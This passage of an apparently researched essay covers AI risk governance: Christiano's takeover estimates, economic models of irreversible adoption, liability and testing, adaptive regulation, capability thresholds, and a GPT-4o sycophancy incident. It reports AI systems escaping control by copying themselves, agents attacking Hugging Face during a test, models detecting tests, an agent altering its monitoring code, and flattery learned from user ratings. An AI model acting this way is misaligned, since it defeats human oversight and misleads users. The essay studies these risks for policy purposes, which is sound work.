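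He also doubts that there will be much time to respond. If AI takes over AI research, each improvement could speed up the next. In his second lecture he pointed to mathematics, where he thought AI had made more progress in October 2026 than people had made in the previous decade. He asked what would happen if AI research went the same way. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that he called the surge in mathematics an "extremely alarming warning shot". This is a looser use of the term, because the surge was a success. Infobae reports that he put the chance of sustained acceleration at about two-thirds, up from one-half two months earlier, but warned that the data were weak. He also cited a test based on freelance jobs of about ten hours, in which the share of work that AI completed acceptably rose from under 2 per cent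 to about 40 per cent in a year.

AI research may not follow the same course as mathematics. Christiano acknowledged that it is messier and depends more on scarce computing power, though companies are investing heavily in automating it. If AI research does speed up, the small steps OpenAI envisions would come so quickly that developers could not study one model properly before the next arrived. People might also find it hard to agree to shut systems down, especially if the AIs interfered with their efforts to coordinate.

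Christiano stressed that he had no quantitative model and that any figure for the risk was a subjective opinion. He thought that if developers built AI as quickly and easily as possible, an AI takeover would be about as likely as not. He expected the real risk to be lower, because they would not take the fastest route, but still exceptionally high.

Christiano's other figures are easy to over-interpret. In September he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4 per cent within one year and 15 per cent within three, according to Infobae. In November, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) gave what looks like a much higher estimate. But his words on a podcast that month, quoted in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026), were "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk over the next year". Four per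 cent could fit that description too, since it is proportionally closer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent. He did say that the risk would be significantly above 10 per cent if developers went ahead at full speed.

Christiano used to expect very powerful AI to take longer. In *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, a 2023 interview, Patel described Christiano's timelines as relatively modest, with a 15 per cent chance by 2030 and 40 per cent by 2040. By November 2026, Christiano put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one-third if development did not slow, and said that his most obvious past mistake had been to underestimate the speed of progress.

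Much depends on whether a similar incident involving a far stronger model would be irrecoverable. Mowshowitz, who writes the blog *Don't Worry About the Vase*, suspects that many people do not believe it would be. He lists several ways it might end better. The AI might get its reward and stop seeking further control, the risks might deter it, or people might notice the problem while they could still fix it. Nobody knows how likely these outcomes are, because no model has yet been strong enough for the question to arise in practice.

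The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, one of the best-known sceptics, still takes the dangers of AI seriously and urged the American Senate to regulate it in 2023. According to Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI*, he told Business Insider before the lectures that AI could worsen serious risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and disinformation, but that he saw no credible scenario in which humanity would die out in the near term. This conflicts only partly with Christiano's warning, because people could permanently lose control of AI and still survive.

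Marcus has argued for decades that neural networks, the kind of program behind today's AI, are unreliable in situations unlike those in their training data. If he is right, an AI attempting a takeover would probably make mistakes in the unfamiliar parts of the plan, and people would have a better chance of stopping it. But good behaviour in familiar tests would also be a poorer guide to how a model behaves elsewhere, as Yudkowsky and Soares fear. The recent gains in mathematics and freelance work suggest that this weakness limits AI less than it used to, though success at those tasks is far from the ability to overpower a government.

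Three years without a takeover would not settle the dispute. Someone who now gives 50 per cent weight each to Christiano's September estimate of 15 per cent and to the view that there is no risk would still give his estimate 46 per cent weight after three safe years.

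## When learning by use is worth the risk

People who disagree about how dangerous a technology is can often agree that they will know more later. Suppose a company wants to flood a wild valley for a reservoir, and a study due next year will show how much people value the valley as it is. If the company floods the valley now, the study will come too late to affect the decision, but if it waits, it can still choose either way.

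Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and a paper by Claude Henry from the same year showed that when an act cannot be undone and more information is coming, keeping the choice open has a value of its own. Anyone who compares only the expected benefits and costs of acting now leaves this value out and will act too readily. Economists call this the *irreversibility effect*. It applies even to someone who does not dislike risk and cares only about the average result.

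*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the effect holds more widely than economists had generally recognised, but that it can fail when people are very unwilling to accept less now in exchange for more later. The argument for waiting also assumes that information will arrive and that waiting does no permanent harm. For example, a patient who puts off an operation until surgeons know more may become too ill to have it.

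### A worked example

Suppose a technology yields 10 in each of two periods if it is safe. It has a 0.1 probability of being dangerous, in which case using it causes a loss of 1,000 and yields nothing. People can learn whether it is safe by the end of the first period, either from research or from a trial at 1 per cent of full scale.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Full use at once | 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 1,000 | −82 |
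| Wait one period for research that does not depend on use | 0.9 × 10 | 9 |
| Trial whose loss shrinks in proportion to its scale | 0.9 × 10.1 − 0.1 × 10 | 8.09 |
| Trial whose loss does not shrink | 0.9 × 10.1 − 0.1 × 1,000 | −90.91 |

Never using the technology is worth 0, and it would be the best choice if no information were coming. Waiting is worth 9, so all of that value comes from the information.

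The irreversibility effect is easier to see if a dangerous technology caused a loss of 100 instead of 1,000. Full use at once would then be worth 18 − 10 = 8, while waiting would still be worth 9. Someone who forgot about the research would go ahead, because 8 is better than nothing.

Waiting is slightly better than even the safer trial if people can learn what they need to know through research. If they can learn it only by using the technology, they learn nothing by waiting, and the safer trial becomes the best choice. Anyone who proposes a pause in AI development therefore has to say what people would learn during it. They could, for example, experiment on weaker models or on copies with planted faults, without using the model that might be dangerous.

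It matters just as much whether a small trial has a small worst case. A coding assistant that writes insecure code will do roughly a hundredth of the harm if a hundredth of the customers have it. But an agent able to escape human control might do so even if only one copy were released. Releasing that agent to a few customers would carry nearly all the risk of full use and bring only a small part of the benefit, which is why the last trial in the table is worth even less than full use.

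A small trial can also miss the danger. If people adopt the technology fully after a trial shows no harm, the safer trial in the table stops being worthwhile when it misses the danger more than about 8 per cent of the time. Developers cannot assume a miss rate that low for models that recognise when they are being tested.

### How fast to adopt

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) extend the choice between now and later to a whole economy. Each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new one may turn out to have very harmful uses, an event they call a disaster. Every sector using it then suffers damage in proportion to how capable the technology has become, and some of those sectors cannot switch back. For example, secondary schools might be unable to give up chatbots even after the chatbots had clearly harmed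 learning.

In this model, people learn simply by waiting. Let μ be the probability that there will ever be a disaster. If there is going to be one, it has a chance of about λ of arriving in any given year. Each year without one lowers μ at the rate

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ)

Acemoglu and Lensman start with a 20 per cent probability (μ) that the technology can cause a disaster and, if it can, a disaster rate (λ) of 5 per cent a year. After 20 years without a disaster, μ falls to about 8 per cent, and after 40 years it falls to about 3 per cent.

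A sector should switch to a new technology when the immediate gain in output exceeds the expected loss from being stuck with the technology after a disaster. Sectors where a disaster would do the least damage reach that point first, so adoption should be gradual. It should usually start slowly and speed up once people are fairly sure that no disaster is coming.

In their numerical example, a disaster causes yearly damage of one to five times what a sector produces with the new technology, and half the sectors using it cannot switch back. The old technology improves by 2 per cent a year. Full adoption of the new one should take about 40 years if it improves by 2.6 per cent a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8 per cent. Their formula implies that the first sectors should switch after about 18 years in the slower case and 9 in the faster one, so the faster-improving technology should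 be introduced sooner but take longer to reach every sector. Its early lead makes it attractive where it can do little damage. In the most dangerous sectors, however, a disaster would be worse because the technology would be more capable, and waiting gives up relatively little when most of the benefits lie far in the future.

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that learning does not depend on use. They argue that people can recognise many misuses before a technology spreads widely. But they accept that early adoption might teach people something, which could justify experiments in a few sectors, and that faster adoption could be best if regulation prevented misuse. If the damage were smaller than the benefits, a faster-improving technology should spread faster.

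In the model, every year without harm also counts as evidence about the technology that people will use later. This is reasonable for a harm such as disinformation, which builds on what today's systems already do. It is doubtful for loss of control because, according to the before-and-after argument, years of safety with AI too weak to overpower people are weak evidence that AI able to do so would be safe.

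### Tests and liability

Companies in this model would adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. The obvious remedy is to make them pay for the rest. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) compares that remedy with compulsory testing. In its model, a developer chooses how novel to make an algorithm, whether to try it on a small group of users first, and whether to release it to everyone. A more novel algorithm is more useful, but its harm to other people is more uncertain.

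They find that even if a regulator approves or refuses each release, developers still gain by designing algorithms that are riskier than society would want. Making developers pay for all the harm they cause solves this problem, as long as they can afford to. But a company usually cannot pay more than it owns, so it will disregard the largest harms.

Combining compulsory tests with this limited liability comes close to the best result. If a test shows that the harm would exceed the company's revenue, the company withdraws the algorithm because it has nothing to gain from releasing it. The main drawback is that testing unnecessarily delays algorithms that are almost certainly safe.

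Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) reached a different conclusion in a later version of the paper, in which developers are more optimistic than society and the regulator cannot tell what they believe. Liability then fails even if companies can pay for all the harm they cause. If, in the worked example, society puts the chance of danger at 10 per cent and the developer puts it at 0.5 per cent, society expects harm of 100 but the developer expects to pay only 5. The developer expects benefits of 19.9, so it releases the technology at once. A tax charged in advance could correct for the difference, but developers would pretend to be pessimistic to pay less.

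In their new solution, the regulator first decides whether an algorithm may go straight to general release or must have a limited trial, then uses the results to approve or withdraw it.

The change arises partly because the later version of the model assumes the algorithm is already designed, so developers cannot choose a riskier design. A regulator who faces both risky designs and optimistic developers would probably want liability as well as approval.

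In both versions, a trial on fewer people does less harm, and the regulator can reverse the release afterwards. The trial in the worked example was worth running under these conditions. If a release cannot be reversed, the regulator in the later version can only allow or forbid it. In the earlier version, a release that cannot be reversed also cannot be tested, and a limit on novelty is enough to produce the best result.

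Guerreiro and colleagues quote Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who says the only way to deal with AI's risks is to "ship product and learn". They also cite the economist Joshua Gans, who found that learning through adoption can justify adopting AI faster if the adoption is reversible. Their real example of limited testing is Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026. Altman's advice fits hazards that a company can observe on a small scale and then correct, like those in Gans's model, but not hazards that a first release could make permanent.

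### Growth against extinction

None of these models puts a value on survival itself. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how great a risk of human extinction people should accept in return for higher living standards. Society chooses to use advanced AI for T years. Consumption per person grows at a rate g while it does so, and each year brings a risk δ of extinction. Expected welfare is proportional to

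e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT))

The first part is the chance of surviving, and the second is the welfare that survivors get from their higher consumption, which starts at c₀. Society should carry on until

v(c) = g/δ

where v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts this at about 6 for an average American today. It rises as people grow richer, because each extra purchase matters less to them and staying alive matters more.

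With growth of 10 per cent a year and a risk of 1 per cent, g/δ is 10, so society should stop when v(c) reaches 10. How long that takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value:

- If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to welfare, which economists call log utility, v(c) rises very slowly. Society should use AI for 40 years and become about 55 times richer, at a one in three risk of extinction.
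- If extra consumption loses its value faster (a risk aversion of 2, in the usual measure), there is a limit to the welfare that any amount of consumption can provide. Society should stop after four and a half years, when it is 57 per cent richer and has run a 4 per cent risk.

If the yearly risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, g/δ is 5. This is below 6, so society should not use the AI at all, whichever measure of welfare it adopts.

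Jones also infers that poor people should be more willing than rich people to gamble on AI, because extra consumption would improve their lives more. Since extinction would kill both groups, a single answer for everyone hides a conflict of interest between them.

In this model, society chooses once and learns nothing along the way, so the model cannot show whether to wait for better information. *‘The AI Dilemma’*, an online extension of Jones's work, considers pauses. Its original table of the best pauses came from faulty code, and a correction in August 2025 showed that pausing is worthwhile for some parameter values.

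### What delay costs

Jones's case for caution is weaker if AI also helps people live longer. Extra years of life lose their value more slowly than extra consumption does, and they can be compared directly with the years of life at risk. A person who expects to live another 40 years and could gain 40 more would accept up to a 50% risk of dying immediately, if the number of years were all that mattered.

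That calculation compares using AI now with never using it, but a delay gives up much less. About 60 million people die each year, out of a world population of roughly 8 billion. If advanced AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, a year's delay would mean 6 million more deaths. Among people now alive, the delay would save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of everyone dying by more than 0.075 percentage points. If AI could prevent every death, the threshold would be 0.75 points. Both thresholds would be lower if we also counted the future generations that extinction would prevent.

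These thresholds are low, but the deaths still count against delay, and they are easy to overlook because nobody can name the people an earlier cure would have saved. Wildavsky's complaint that blocked trials leave existing dangers in place applies here. A delay also saves lives only if it reduces the risk. If developers learn nothing during the year and then release the same model, the 6 million people will have died without making the release any safer.

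A delay also postpones fewer of AI's benefits when it targets the hazard that people cannot test more narrowly. For example, a pause in building the most capable agents need not stop researchers from using existing models to look for drugs.

### Rivals that will not wait

One company's patience may achieve little if its rivals go ahead. Suppose two companies could use the technology in the worked example, and that either one, by using it, would cause the full loss of 1,000 to both if it were dangerous. The first company's expected results are:

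| | Rival waits | Rival goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| First company waits | 9 | −91 |
| First company goes ahead | −82 | −82 |

If the rival goes ahead, the first company does better to go ahead too, because it will suffer any disaster either way. But if it trusts the rival to wait, it does better to wait. Two companies in this position need a way to reassure each other that they will wait, and neither gains by breaking an agreement to wait while the other keeps it.

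The agreement is harder to keep if a company cannot lose as much as society can. If the most it can lose is 50, going ahead while its rival waits is worth 18 − 5 = 13, compared with 9 for waiting. It then has a reason to go ahead whatever its rival does. So does a company that thinks the chance of danger is only 0.5 per cent. An agreement between such companies would need outside enforcement.

The same problem arises between countries. In the earlier version of their paper, Guerreiro and colleagues found that each country can regulate AI by itself if the harm stays within its borders, but that harm that crosses borders generally requires cooperation. Loss of control would cross borders. The possibility that rivals may not wait is therefore a good reason not to rely on one company or country to hold back, but it is also a reason for all of them to seek an agreement.

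### Probabilities without an agreed basis

The answers also depend on numbers that nobody knows how to measure. Jones calls his yearly risks of 1 and 2 per cent "completely made up". Acemoglu and Lensman took a median estimate of about 10 per cent for existential risk from a survey of AI experts, then doubled it to allow for lesser disasters. They acknowledge a "huge amount of uncertainty" about the values in their model.

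Small differences in the estimated risk can reverse the advice. In the worked example, full use at once is better than waiting if the chance of danger is below about 1 per cent. At 0.5 per cent, full use is worth 14.9 and waiting is worth 9.95. In Jones's model with log utility, raising the yearly risk from 1 to 2 per cent changes the best policy from 40 years of rapid growth to none. Neither model can settle whether a government should proceed, because informed people's estimates of the risk fall on both sides of these thresholds.

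If one copy can cause the whole loss, a small trial is worth less than full use however likely that loss is, because it carries the same risk and brings less benefit. Someone who thinks the risk is tiny should prefer full release, and someone who thinks it is large should prefer to wait or refuse. A company may still have good reason to begin with a few customers, because a limited release can reveal ordinary faults while few people are affected, but keeping the number of customers small does not protect against an agent that needs only one copy to escape.

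## Regulation designed to change with evidence

*Adaptive regulation* consists of rules with a built-in procedure for revising them as evidence arrives. It lets a government regulate a technology now without deciding permanently how strictly to control it.

Rules designed to change with evidence need not be lenient. The first American guidelines on recombinant DNA were strict, and NIH relaxed them as experiments showed that the risk was low. Frequent amendment does not by itself make a rule adaptive. A parliament might rewrite its tax code after every election because each new majority wants different taxes, without learning anything from how the old ones worked.

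### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge explained why it is hard to know when to regulate. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are obvious, companies have invested in the technology and customers depend on it. Edge's *The Collingridge Dilemma* quotes his summary: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". In 1905, for example, a city could easily have kept cars out of its centre, but nobody could have warned the council about smog. By 1960 the smog was obvious, but half the city's residents lived in suburbs they could leave only by car.

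Poor foresight is only part of why regulators wait. *Social Control of Technological Risks* points out that many effects appear only once people use a technology on a large scale, and by then it is already part of their lives.

Some people, including the bioethicist Wendell Wallach, conclude that governments should influence a technology early, before it becomes entrenched. The policy analyst Adam Thierer disputes such proposals, including one to regulate AI "early and often", in *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (Technology Liberation Front, 2018).

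Collingridge advised people to prefer decisions that are easy to correct. As Genus and Stirling explain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, this means keeping several options open so that people do not depend on one technology. It also means considering the *control cost*, the cost of remedying a mistaken decision, and choosing options with low fixed costs when the control cost cannot be estimated. The best choices are insensitive to error, meaning that people can discover and remedy a mistake quickly and end up little worse off than if they had chosen correctly.

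A city that needs more public transport can lease buses or dig an underground line. The line may be cheaper per passenger if the forecasts are right. If they are wrong, the city can return the buses within months but cannot recover the money spent on the tunnel. Collingridge accepted that flexibility often means giving up economies of scale. He thought long construction times, large units, heavy investment and specialised infrastructure were signs that a technology would be hard to correct, and he found them in nuclear power and the American space shuttle.

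AI has some of these signs. Data centres are expensive and specialised. Competition, which Collingridge also regarded as an obstacle, discourages companies from exploring alternatives. But by his standard, a model that runs only on its developer's computers is much easier to correct than one whose weights anyone can download. He also wanted people to avoid decisions they could not take in small steps. His advice therefore favours refusing a technology whose failure nobody could reverse, rather than watching it closely.

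### Reviews on a schedule

The simplest adaptive rule includes a date for its own review. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, looked for American programmes that had committed in advance to reconsidering a rule and also gathered new evidence for doing so. Only five of the 32 candidates they examined qualified. The researchers excluded more than half because they could not confirm that the reviews had happened or had changed anything of substance. Some of the others changed rules without collecting evidence. The highway safety agency studied the effects of its old rules but, as far as its staff knew, did not use the results to adjust them.

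The most developed of the five covers air pollution. In 1977 Congress required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review its air quality standards every five years. EPA scientists summarise the research on a pollutant, and a committee of outside specialists checks their summary. Policy officials then consider whether to recommend a new standard, and the head of the agency decides.

These reviews changed how the United States regulates *particulate matter*, the soot and dust in the air. The original standard counted particles of nearly all sizes and was aimed at visible smoke. Research then linked the worst health effects to smaller particles. In 1987 the EPA switched to particles less than 10 micrometres across, and in 1997 it added a limit for those below 2.5 micrometres, about a thirtieth of the width of a human hair. Congress also paid for a ten-year research programme to inform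 the next reviews. Estimates cited by McCray and colleagues imply that controlling these particles accounts for about two-thirds of the benefits of all federal regulation.

The EPA revised the particulate standard about once a decade, in 1987, 1997 and 2006, although the law required a review every five years. It began several reviews only after opponents sued and a court ordered it to proceed. Across pollutants, it tightened some standards and relaxed others.

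All five programmes separate the people who assess the evidence from those who change the rule. In aviation, reviews follow accidents rather than a fixed schedule. The NTSB investigates, and the FAA decides what airlines must do. The two belonged to the same government department until Congress made the NTSB independent in 1975, after cargo doors had failed on DC-10 airliners and critics had accused the FAA, the manufacturer and the White House of resisting the NTSB's recommendations.

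Many other laws require reviews. Lori Bennear and Jonathan Wiener of Duke University found at least 40 such laws in the United States (*Pursuing Periodic Review of Agency Regulation*, The Regulatory Review, 2021). Agencies carry out the reviews unevenly, and are more likely to conduct them if the law sets a definite number of years. One reason for the neglect is that an agency faces no penalty for ignoring a general requirement to review rules that affect small businesses, according to the Mercatus Center. Another is that reviews take staff away from other work. In their full report, *Periodic Review of Agency Regulation* (2021), Bennear and Wiener add that an agency may avoid asking companies for data when it first makes a rule, because the reporting counts as a cost of the rule. The agency then has little data to review later.

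Laws rarely explain why they require a review every five years rather than every two or ten. Bennear and Wiener recommend more frequent reviews where conditions change quickly and less frequent ones where reviews are costly. A simple model makes this more precise. Suppose that each review costs K, and that t years after a review the outdated rule costs society at a yearly rate of a × t. If reviews take place every T years, the average cost per year is

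K/T + aT/2

This is lowest when T = √(2K/a). If five years is right for air pollution, and rules for AI go out of date 100 times as fast, AI rules need a review every six months. The model assumes that the cost of an outdated rule builds up gradually. If one event between reviews could do permanent damage, frequent reviews would offer much less protection.

A fixed review interval can also become unsuitable. ACUS, the body that advises American agencies on procedure, describes an alternative in its recommendation *Periodic Retrospective Review*. Each time an agency completes a review, it sets the date of the next one.

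### Supervised trials

In a *regulatory sandbox*, a regulator lets a company try a new product on a limited number of real customers under supervision, sometimes with a few rules relaxed. (Developers also use "sandbox" to mean an isolated environment for testing agents.) Britain's financial regulator opened a well-known regulatory sandbox in 2016. The company and the regulator agree in advance who may take part, how long the trial will last and how the company will compensate customers if something goes wrong. Trials typically last a few months. The regulator then decides whether the company may sell the product more widely, and may also learn that one of its own rules makes no sense for the new product.

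The European Union's AI Act provides for sandboxes run by national authorities. An authority can suspend a trial if a serious risk cannot be adequately reduced. A participating company receives a report that it can use to show it complies with the law, but it remains liable for any damage it causes.

A sandbox is adaptive only if its results reach the people who write the rules. The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Trial and Error* suggests that agencies sometimes design a rule so that they can test its effect and easily readjust it. For example, a regulator could introduce a requirement in one region first and compare the results with those elsewhere.

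There is better evidence that sandboxes help companies than that they improve rules. Cornelli and colleagues, in *Inside the regulatory sandbox* (2020), found that companies entering the British sandbox raised about 15 per cent more capital over the next two years. Investors evidently valued the regulator's attention. The study did not measure whether customers were safer.

An AI sandbox, like any other small trial, limits harm only if fewer users means less damage. At the conference reported in Computer Weekly's *AI safety cannot wait for a ‘Chernobyl moment’, experts warn*, Rebecca Finlay, head of the Partnership on AI, said that companies should start with lower-risk pilots. She would decide how closely to monitor an agent based on the stakes of its task, its access and whether anyone can reverse its actions. An agent that books meeting rooms would pose little risk on all three counts,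 unlike one that can alter the code of its own monitoring system.

### Thresholds that trigger duties

A rule can also specify in advance what a developer must do when a model reaches a certain level of ability. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) describes how the leading AI companies use such *capability thresholds* in their policies. Anthropic has AI Safety Levels, OpenAI has High and Critical levels, and Google DeepMind has Critical Capability Levels. Officials named in each company's policy use evidence from an evaluation to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

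A developer can tighten safeguards before release. In May 2025 Anthropic applied its third safety level to Claude Opus 4, with tighter security and stronger filters against requests for help with weapons. It did so because it could no longer rule out that the model was dangerous enough to need them, though it had not established that it was.

Some thresholds are set in law. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer then has two weeks to notify the European Commission. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law. Computation is easy to measure but is only a proxy for a model's ability.

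Thresholds can work much faster than scheduled reviews because people have already decided how to respond to a given result. But they depend entirely on the evaluations, so a model whose abilities the tests miss will not trigger any new duties. Mengesha notes that if a threshold is too low, false alarms damage its credibility and create pressure to relax it. Harm can also build up unnoticed when a threshold is too high.

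Companies' thresholds also leave out dangers outside their categories. One of Mengesha's examples is a model that copies itself to outside computers but fails to improve itself, so nobody is sure how serious the situation is. He proposes a public registry of such scenarios. AI companies, cloud providers and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority running the registry would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans. A company might also have to post a bond, which it would lose if it failed to act as promised.

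The registry would let people learn from drills and from one another's plans, without waiting for an accident. Mengesha thinks this is necessary because AI failures may be too severe and too fast for institutions to learn by doing. But the registry could cover only scenarios that someone had imagined, and a plan that seems sound may fail in a real emergency.

### The case for resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make perhaps the best case that societies can govern AI by adapting to it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity, which took decades to transform the economy because factories had to reorganise to make full use of it. They expect AI to spread slowly too, especially where mistakes can kill people. A model may improve quickly in the laboratory, but hospitals and power companies will not let it make important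 decisions until it has proved reliable in less important ones. An agent that pursued its instructions in an absurd and destructive way would therefore normally fail at a minor task first.

They also argue that much of the protection can come from outside the model. An email filter can stop a fraudulent message whether a person or a machine wrote it. Companies can limit what an agent has permission to do, keep records of its actions and install automatic cut-outs, as they do for other unreliable equipment. Making a model safe in itself is harder, because whether an action does harm often depends on circumstances the model has no information about.

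Narayanan and Kapoor recognise that people disagree deeply about the risks of AI and have no agreed way to estimate them. They therefore favour policies that would help under many assumptions, such as stronger cyber defences, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. They oppose trying to confine powerful AI to a few trusted organisations, which they think would create single points of failure and leave everyone else less prepared if it spread anyway. Like Wildavsky, they prefer resilience, but they explain in more detail what should absorb the harm.

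Thierer (2023), in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, reaches a similar position by focusing on the costs of caution. He defends "permissionless innovation", a general freedom to develop AI without prior approval. He objects to requiring approval largely for Wildavsky's reason, that it blocks learning by trial and error. He considers international pauses futile because rival countries will not agree to them. He accepts precaution in particular cases, such as large-scale police use of facial recognition.

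Thierer writes in *Governing Emerging Technology in an Age of Policy Fragmentation and Disequilibrium* that Congress and the agencies cannot keep up with emerging technology, and that *soft law* is filling the gap. Soft law consists of informal standards and agreements that companies, professional bodies and officials can revise without legislation. This makes mistakes easy to correct, but it also lets companies easily abandon good rules that they find inconvenient.

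The argument from slow adoption is strong for harms that arise when hospitals, banks or schools use AI, but much weaker for harms that arise inside AI companies. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before any customer had decided whether to trust them, so customers' caution offered no protection. Developers also adopt their newest models faster than anyone else. Still, the attack was a failure that people survived and could study, as Narayanan and Kapoor would predict.

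Narayanan and Kapoor's disagreement with people who fear loss of control is partly about timing. In November 2025 they published a joint essay with the *AI 2027* forecasters, whose scenario has AI rapidly escaping human control. Both sides agreed that AI able to do everything people can do would not be a normal technology if companies built and deployed it in the near future. Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect that to happen. If they are wrong, their case for relying on resilience would be much weaker.

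### Slow rules and missing evidence

The AI Act shows how a rule can go out of date before it takes effect. The April 2021 draft assigned AI systems a level of risk based on their purpose, such as education or policing. ChatGPT, which appeared in November 2022, had no single purpose. Legislators added duties for general-purpose models, which began to apply in August 2025, more than four years after the first draft. *Adaptive regulation* uses this history to argue that even broad principles need a procedure for revision, because they can rest on assumptions about the technology that turn out to be wrong.

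Even some people in the industry accept that ordinary rule-making is too slow. At a conference covered by Computer Weekly, Google's head of public policy, Karan Bhatia, called for regulators and companies to share information constantly and revise the options as they go. Georgetown Law (2025) recommends experimental approaches to regulating digital systems, partly to help regulators act sooner.

Even when regulators work closely with companies, the companies still control much of the evidence. They run most of the evaluations that show whether their models have reached the companies' own thresholds, and they know the most about how their models behave in use. Collingridge studied a similar problem with lead. From the 1920s, Robert Kehoe, a scientist paid by the makers of leaded petrol, dominated research on its effects. Genus and Stirling note that his findings determined a limit for safe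 exposure that turned out to be wrong. A regulator who reviewed that limit every five years would have relied mostly on Kehoe's research.

*From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (Paz, 2025) argues that companies may also respond to the rules by splitting up or relabeling a system to keep it out of a strictly regulated category. The official figures then improve while the harm continues somewhere less visible. The paper offers little direct evidence that this has happened with AI, though the incentive is clear. Regulators could reduce the problem by monitoring harm across the whole market as well as checking whether each company complies.

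### When revision loosens a rule

A procedure that can tighten a rule can also loosen it. Loosening is sometimes right, as it was for recombinant DNA after experiments showed that the risk was low. Two changes in 2026 were made for other kinds of reasons.

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause development if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company dropped this pledge from its policy in February 2026 and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace and the world might become less safe. The new policy instead requires the company to publish safety plans and regular risk reports.

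Anthropic's reasoning is sound if its rivals really would carry on. An earlier version of its policy had allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without them. But the evidence behind the change was about how competitors behaved, and did not show that the models were less dangerous or the safeguards better. The company also wrote the rule, judged the evidence and made the change itself, whereas the American air pollution programme divides that work between different groups.

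The second change delayed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, which were due to begin on 2 August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law took effect on 27 July. It postponed the duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. The Commission had proposed a delay because the technical standards that companies needed to comply were not ready, and several countries had not appointed authorities to enforce the rules. Critics saw the delay as a concession to industry.

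The Commission had a real difficulty, because a company cannot easily meet a requirement that nobody has spelled out. But the evidence concerned the readiness of regulators and companies, and did not show whether the systems were safe. Because of the delay, regulators will get no experience of how the duties work in practice until the end of 2027, so any earlier review will have little evidence to draw on. The same law tightened the rules in one respect, by banning AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent or images of child sexual abuse.

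Legislators could make unjustified loosening harder while still allowing rules to change. They could let a regulator tighten a safeguard on preliminary evidence but relax it only after an independent body had found that the danger was smaller or that another safeguard worked as well. This would sometimes keep an unnecessary rule in force for too long, which may not be justified when people could repair the harm but probably is when they could not. It would not solve Anthropic's problem, because a company bound by such a rule would still have competitors in countries without one.

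### What adaptive rules take for granted

Adaptive rules can help most with two of the six conditions for trial and repair: noticing failures and tracing their causes. A law can require companies to report incidents, keep records and admit independent investigators. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution told the same conference that this evidence has to keep coming after release.

Rules can also spread a lesson from one company to the rest, as the FAA does when it orders every airline to replace the same rivets. But they cannot ensure that a lesson from one model will hold for a more capable one. Rules can speed up repairs by specifying in advance what a company must do, and limiting how quickly companies expand the use of a new model would allow more time for repairs.

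The other two conditions, that failures begin small and that engineers can repair them, depend mostly on the technology. Staged release keeps the first failure small if the damage depends on the number of users. A regulator can order a company to withdraw a faulty model, but the order will do little if the model has already copied itself elsewhere. An adaptive rule for loss of control would have to respond to evidence that appears before the failure. A capability threshold could do this if an evaluation detected the capability in time.

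## How failures of AI systems have been found and repaired so far

Trial and repair, like adaptive regulation, depends on someone noticing a failure soon enough to act on it. Since the spring of 2025, AI companies have published enough dates to show how long this takes. In the quickest case, OpenAI found and removed a fault within about five days. In the slowest, Anthropic took at least seven months, and about 13 by one account, to notice what one of its models had done.

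### An update that flattered its users

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT. The new version praised almost any idea users put to it, a fault researchers call *sycophancy*. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread complaints that the model supported even delusions and destructive plans. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had recognised the problem from users' reactions and its own monitoring. That night it changed the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

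OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it, and its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the tests missed the fault. The update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. One of them used the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give to answers as an extra reward in training. People often prefer answers that agree with them, so this reward favoured agreement. Together, the changes weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery.

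None of the automatic tests OpenAI required before release measured sycophancy. A small group of users tried the new version and liked it. Some of the company's expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the favourable numbers and released it.

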